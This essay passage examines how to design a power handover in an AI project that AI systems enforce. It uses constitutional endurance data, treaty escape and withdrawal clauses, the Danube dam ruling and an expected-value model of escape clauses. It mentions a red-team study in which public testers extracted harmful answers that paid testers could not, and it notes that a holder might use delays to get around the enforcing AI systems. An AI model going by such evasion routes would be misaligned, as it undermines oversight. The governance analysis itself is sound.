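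In this explanation, a leader wants more power than the constitution allows. If the constitution is easy to amend, the leader amends it, and if it is hard to amend, the leader may throw it out. An easily amended constitution therefore lasts longer, but its limits on the leader may not last any longer than those in a rigid one.

A presidential term limit is a small handover of power with a fixed date, and Elkins and colleagues describe what happened to several. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia won amendments that lifted the limits on their own re-election. Elkins and colleagues count these constitutions as lasting because they survived, even though the presidents no longer had to leave on the original date. In Peru and Venezuela, hostile legislatures stood in the way of amendment, so Presidents Alberto Fujimori and Hugo Chávez replaced the constitutions. In 1937 President Getúlio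 Vargas of Brazil declared void a constitution that would have barred his re-election the next year. Mexico, by contrast, has kept its limit of one presidential term since 1917, which the researchers credit largely to respect for its constitution.

The gap between 70% and 13% concerns whether a document lasts, but the drafters of a handover need to know whether the holder of power will leave. The evidence on term limits suggests that an easy amendment rule can help a holder stay, and that a hard one may not stop a holder who is strong enough to ignore it.

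The estimate has another weakness. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), by Ginsburg and Melton, concludes that a country's amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than its "amendment culture", the shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable. They measured this culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. Critics object that countries often keep their amendment rule when they replace a constitution, so the measure may partly reflect the rule itself. Either way, writing an easier amendment procedure into a treaty might change much less than the 2007 figures imply. A new AI project would also have no earlier constitution and no habits of amendment.

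The researchers expected constitutions written under foreign occupation, like West Germany's, to end sooner, but they found no clear effect. They also expected long, detailed texts to be brittle, yet these lasted slightly longer than short ones. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* lists specific detail, flexibility and public inclusion among the features that can help a constitution endure. Cyprus's trouble may therefore have come less from having detailed rules than from making them impossible to change and giving each side so many vetoes.

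The article *Amendment* argues that if nobody can lawfully change a constitution, it drifts away from circumstances and the risk of revolution grows. If change is too easy, a majority taken with a new idea can sweep away basic principles. Norway's constitution, which is more than 200 years old, addresses both risks with a delay. Politicians must propose an amendment soon after one general election and can vote on it only after the next, according to the news site The Local. Ginsburg and Melton attribute the constitution's long life to how easy it is to change. The delay also means that politicians must face the voters before they can amend the limits on their own power.

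### How states limit their treaties

States seldom bind themselves without any way out. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, a 2005 paper by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, tested when states give agreements an end date, using a random sample from the four main areas of international relations. States chose end dates more often when they were less certain about the future and more averse to risk, and less often when an end date had greater drawbacks.

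Koremenos later built a larger dataset of agreements, more than half of which have a limited term. Many of these lead to another limited agreement. About 70% of the agreements allow members to withdraw, but only 19% contain an escape clause, which lets a member temporarily suspend a promise without leaving or rewriting the agreement. Finke cites a study of 86 agreements by Koremenos and Allison Nau, in which most notice periods for withdrawal were longer than the four months he proposed for an AI agreement.

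These figures show what governments chose, which may not be what worked best. They suggest that a handover treaty with no exit, end date or amendment path would be unusual. States normally have such ways out even though no machine enforces their treaties, and they would have more reason to want them in a treaty that AI systems enforce.

### When circumstances change

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to end or leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot use this exit if its own breach caused the change.

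The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, applied these tests strictly in 1997. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build linked dams on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989 over environmental fears, and in 1992 it announced that the treaty was over. Czechoslovakia built its own version of the project and diverted the river that October. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up.

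Hungary argued that communism had ended, the project had become less profitable, and both environmental knowledge and environmental law had advanced. The court found that the political changes were not closely enough tied to the treaty's purpose, and that the fall in profits was not drastic. It also found that the environmental advances were not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty had articles that let the parties adapt the project to them. The court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity because the danger in 1989 was neither certain nor imminent enough. It held that both states had broken the treaty, that the treaty was still in force, and that they had to negotiate over how to carry it out.

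Article 62 would probably not help the parties to an AI handover much. They would sign because they expected AI to change the world, so a court could easily find that they had foreseen the change. The obligation might not change much either, since the duty to transfer a set of models would be the same after the recipient had collapsed, even though carrying it out would be disastrous.

Finke thinks a state outside an AI agreement could plausibly trigger Article 62 by gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But he also recommends a withdrawal clause for that situation, which would be evidence that the members had foreseen it. The Danube ruling suggests that a party has less chance of getting out of a treaty under general law when the treaty has its own means of adjustment. This helps the drafters of a lock, who can allow narrow changes within the terms and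 so give the holder fewer arguments for leaving them altogether.

The court ruled eight years after Hungary stopped work. During rapid AI progress, a holder of power could make irreversible changes while waiting that long for a ruling.

### What it should cost to use an escape clause

Drafters who include an escape clause have to prevent its holder from using it at will. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argued that using the clause must carry some penalty. In their model, two governments promise each other low trade barriers, but now and then an industry in one country presses hard for protection, at times neither government can predict.

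If a trade agreement has no escape clause, a government under enough pressure breaks it, and the other side's retaliation may end the agreement. An escape clause lets the government raise its trade barriers for a while, accept a penalty and then return to the agreement. The other side tolerates this because it may need the same relief later. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, nobody uses the clause, and a government in serious trouble leaves the agreement instead.

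Trade records support part of this. Under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, a government that used the escape clause had to compensate the exporting country or face retaliation. Governments used it only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They used the less burdensome rules against dumping, the sale of exports at unfairly low prices, over 2,000 times between 1970 and the mid-1990s. Negotiators later made the escape clause less burdensome by suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years of each use. The figures show that governments prefer less burdensome exits, though the dumping rules also required a different kind of proof. They don't show how burdensome an exit should be.

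A handover differs from trade in ways that weaken the argument for an escape clause. Governments trade every year, so one that uses the clause can return and rebuild trust, but a project hands over power only once. The recipient also has no reason to tolerate a delay in the hope of using the clause itself, because only the holder has power to keep. And a financial penalty may not deter a holder that AI has made far richer, which is the power shift problem that Patell and Guest described.

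The penalty could instead be a loss of power. Moorhouse suggests, in the Forethought paper on early deals, that a party could let AI systems damage its own assets if it broke an agreement, by enough to remove the temptation to break it. In a milder version for a handover, the enforcing systems might switch off a tenth of the project's original computing power for each month of delay, leaving the holder with none after ten months. This would hurt everyone who depended on those computers. Other parties would also have to check that the systems would do it, which Moorhouse considers difficult.

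Rosendorff and Milner noted that arms control treaties often let members withdraw but seldom let them suspend their obligations temporarily. They attribute this to leaders facing fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. Another possible reason, which matters more for AI, is that a country can recover from a year of its partner's tariffs, but a year in which one side builds weapons or trains models freely could settle which side dominates.

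### A simple model of an escape clause

A rough calculation can show how reliable an escape clause has to be. The numbers are illustrative and come from none of the cases.

Suppose a handover is harmful with probability q, causing a loss L, and otherwise brings a benefit B. Keeping power where it is has a value of zero. An escape clause stops a harmful handover with probability d, but the current holder also uses it to stop a good one with probability a.

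- Rigid rule: (1 − q)·B − q·L
- Rule with an escape clause: (1 − a)·(1 − q)·B − (1 − d)·q·L

On average, the clause prevents d·q·L of harm and destroys a·(1 − q)·B of benefit, so it is worth including when the first is greater than the second.

Let q be 0.1, L be 5B and d be 0.8. The rigid rule is worth 0.9B − 0.5B, or 0.4B.

| Chance that the holder stops a good handover (a) | Value with the clause | Compared with the rigid rule |
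|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.62B | Better |
| About 0.44 | 0.40B | The same |
| 0.6 | 0.26B | Worse |

The clause therefore helps even if the holder abuses it fairly often, but how much abuse it can withstand depends on the chance of harm. If q is 0.05, the break-even point falls to about 0.21. If q is 0.2, the rigid handover is worth −0.2B, less than leaving power where it is, and adding the clause can't make the outcome worse than that even if the holder stops every good handover.

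The weakest assumption is that the outcome has a value of zero if the holder keeps power. People who want a handover usually fear what the holder would do with it. If that outcome is instead valued at −B, stopping a good handover loses 2B and stopping a harmful one saves only 4B, so the break-even point drops from about 0.44 to about 0.18. Someone who fears the holder and someone who fears the recipient can therefore agree on every other number and still disagree about the clause.

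The model also treats d and a as separate, although one judge would probably decide both, and a judge who is quick to stop harmful handovers may also stop good ones. It ignores that an escape clause gives the holder a reason to keep the recipient weak, which would raise q. It adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, and it assumes that a stopped handover never resumes. Drafters don't know q or L, because the harms that matter most may be ones they failed to imagine. Some parties may refuse to sign a handover without an escape clause, which Rosendorff and Milner found was often true of trade agreements.

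### A date with a condition attached

Drafters could fix a date for the handover and add a narrow condition that postpones it. The transfer then goes ahead unless someone proves that the condition has been met. Bosnia's terms instead blocked the transfer until its conditions were shown to be met, so every disagreement kept the supervisors in place.

A holder who wants to stay will look for evidence that the condition applies, or create it. The drafters could reduce this risk by letting only the recipient ask for a postponement. Such a right would have helped the Afghan government and the independence parties in New Caledonia, and it would deny the holder an excuse to delay.

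A rule that lets the recipient postpone the handover would fail if the holder controlled the recipient. A captured council could ask for one postponement after another, and each request would look voluntary. The terms would still need a limit on the total delay.

### Short, expensive delays

An escape clause does much better in the model if it can only delay a handover. With the other numbers unchanged, suppose that a delay loses a fifth of a good handover's value, and that the extra time lets the parties prevent the harm in half of the harmful handovers the clause delays. The other half still do their full damage. The clause then prevents losses of 0.2B on average. A holder who used it every time would destroy only 0.18B on average, so the clause is worth having however often the holder abuses it.

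That result depends on the delay ending, which neither Intelsat's interim terms nor Bosnia's conditions guaranteed. An AI system could strictly enforce a time limit, which is probably the best use for rigid enforcement. Drafters can be flexible about the reasons for a delay if nobody can extend its maximum length.

Any delay still gives a holder who wants to stay in power more time. If AI systems are improving quickly, a one-year extension might be enough for the holder to get around the enforcing systems. The delay should therefore be shorter when the holder's power is growing faster. A delay that shrinks the holder's computing power would be safer than one that lets it grow.

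Limiting extensions also has a drawback, because the transfer goes ahead after the last one even if the recipient is still unready. In the model, every harmful handover that the parties fail to fix in time goes ahead.

### Handing over in stages

A staged handover lets people discover mistakes while they are still small. Comsat kept running the satellites while a new director general learned the work, and the Allies returned powers to West Germany over several years. In Afghanistan, command and technical support left together, so there was little time to find and fix mistakes.

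A holder can complete the stages that give up little power and withhold the one that matters. France transferred schools and employment law to New Caledonia but kept defence, justice and the currency. The largest rollups have given code some control but kept their emergency councils. These may be reasonable choices, but a holder who wanted to keep power could do the same and cite the completed stages as proof of good faith.

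Moorhouse discusses a similar problem between rival powers that grow side by side and punish each other's small violations. He concludes that such punishment works only if each side can see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The same conditions apply to a handover in stages. Each transfer should leave the holder too weak to take back the earlier ones, so the drafters can't simply leave the most important power until last. In an AI project, the recipient might get part of the encryption key to the models early, before it could run them. The recipient could then stop the holder from moving a stored model, but couldn't misuse the model itself.

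The holder will object that an unready recipient should not receive a decisive power early. Giving such a recipient a power to block is safer than giving it a power to act, but too many vetoes can stop a government from working, as they did in Cyprus.

### A judge from outside

Whoever holds power should not decide whether the recipient is ready for it. The Steering Board's role in judging Bosnia's progress is the clearest warning, and OpenAI and Microsoft accepted the principle when they left it to an expert panel to determine whether AGI has been reached.

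The wording of the question matters as much as the choice of judge. Finke considered asking an expert council to estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe if the limits ended. Governments that disagreed with the council about which risks count or how cautious to be would see its verdict as a loss of sovereignty. He also considered narrower technical questions, such as whether a system resists attempts to make it produce harmful answers.

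A narrow test can still mislead. In one study Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. So an outside judge would need to run open tests as well as read the project's own results.

AI systems could do some of the judging. Moorhouse describes two people who have an AI settle a bet, agreeing in advance on a developer they both trust, the exact question, the date and the tests for fairness that the AI must pass. The parties to a handover could do the same, though they would have to negotiate the choice of AI and the question.

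A holder that wants to stay can try to influence any of these judges. It may pay the experts, control the evidence, or warn of dangers that only it can see. It can also gain by preventing a decision, so power should pass by default if the judge has not ruled by the date. The holder also has less reason to capture a judge who can only postpone the transfer for a fixed time than one who can cancel it.

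### An end date for the lock

Drafters could also let the lock itself expire, as the ban on amending the US slave trade clause did in 1808. Elkins and colleagues mention a Bolivian constitution of 1828 that forbade any amendment until 1838. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should itself expire after nineteen years, by which time he estimated most of the adults who had adopted it would be dead.

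An expiring lock limits how long a mistake can last, but it is also the option that most helps a holder who wants to stay in power. If the AI systems stop enforcing the terms ten years after signature and the handover has not happened by then, the holder is no longer bound by them, so it would have a reason to cause delays throughout the ninth year.

The lock should therefore expire a set time after the handover is complete, not a set time after signing. By then the holder would have given up its power, and the recipient would gain the freedom to change the rules. The recipient could do so through something like Norway's procedure, with one vote to propose a change and another after its members have faced an election or a new appointment.

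A handover may also never happen because its trigger has become impossible to meet. To prevent this, the terms would need a final date on which power passes even if the trigger has not been met, and a recipient who can take it. If the original recipient has collapsed or been captured, an AI system with no instructions about a replacement would have to choose between giving power to the wrong body and leaving it with the current holder.
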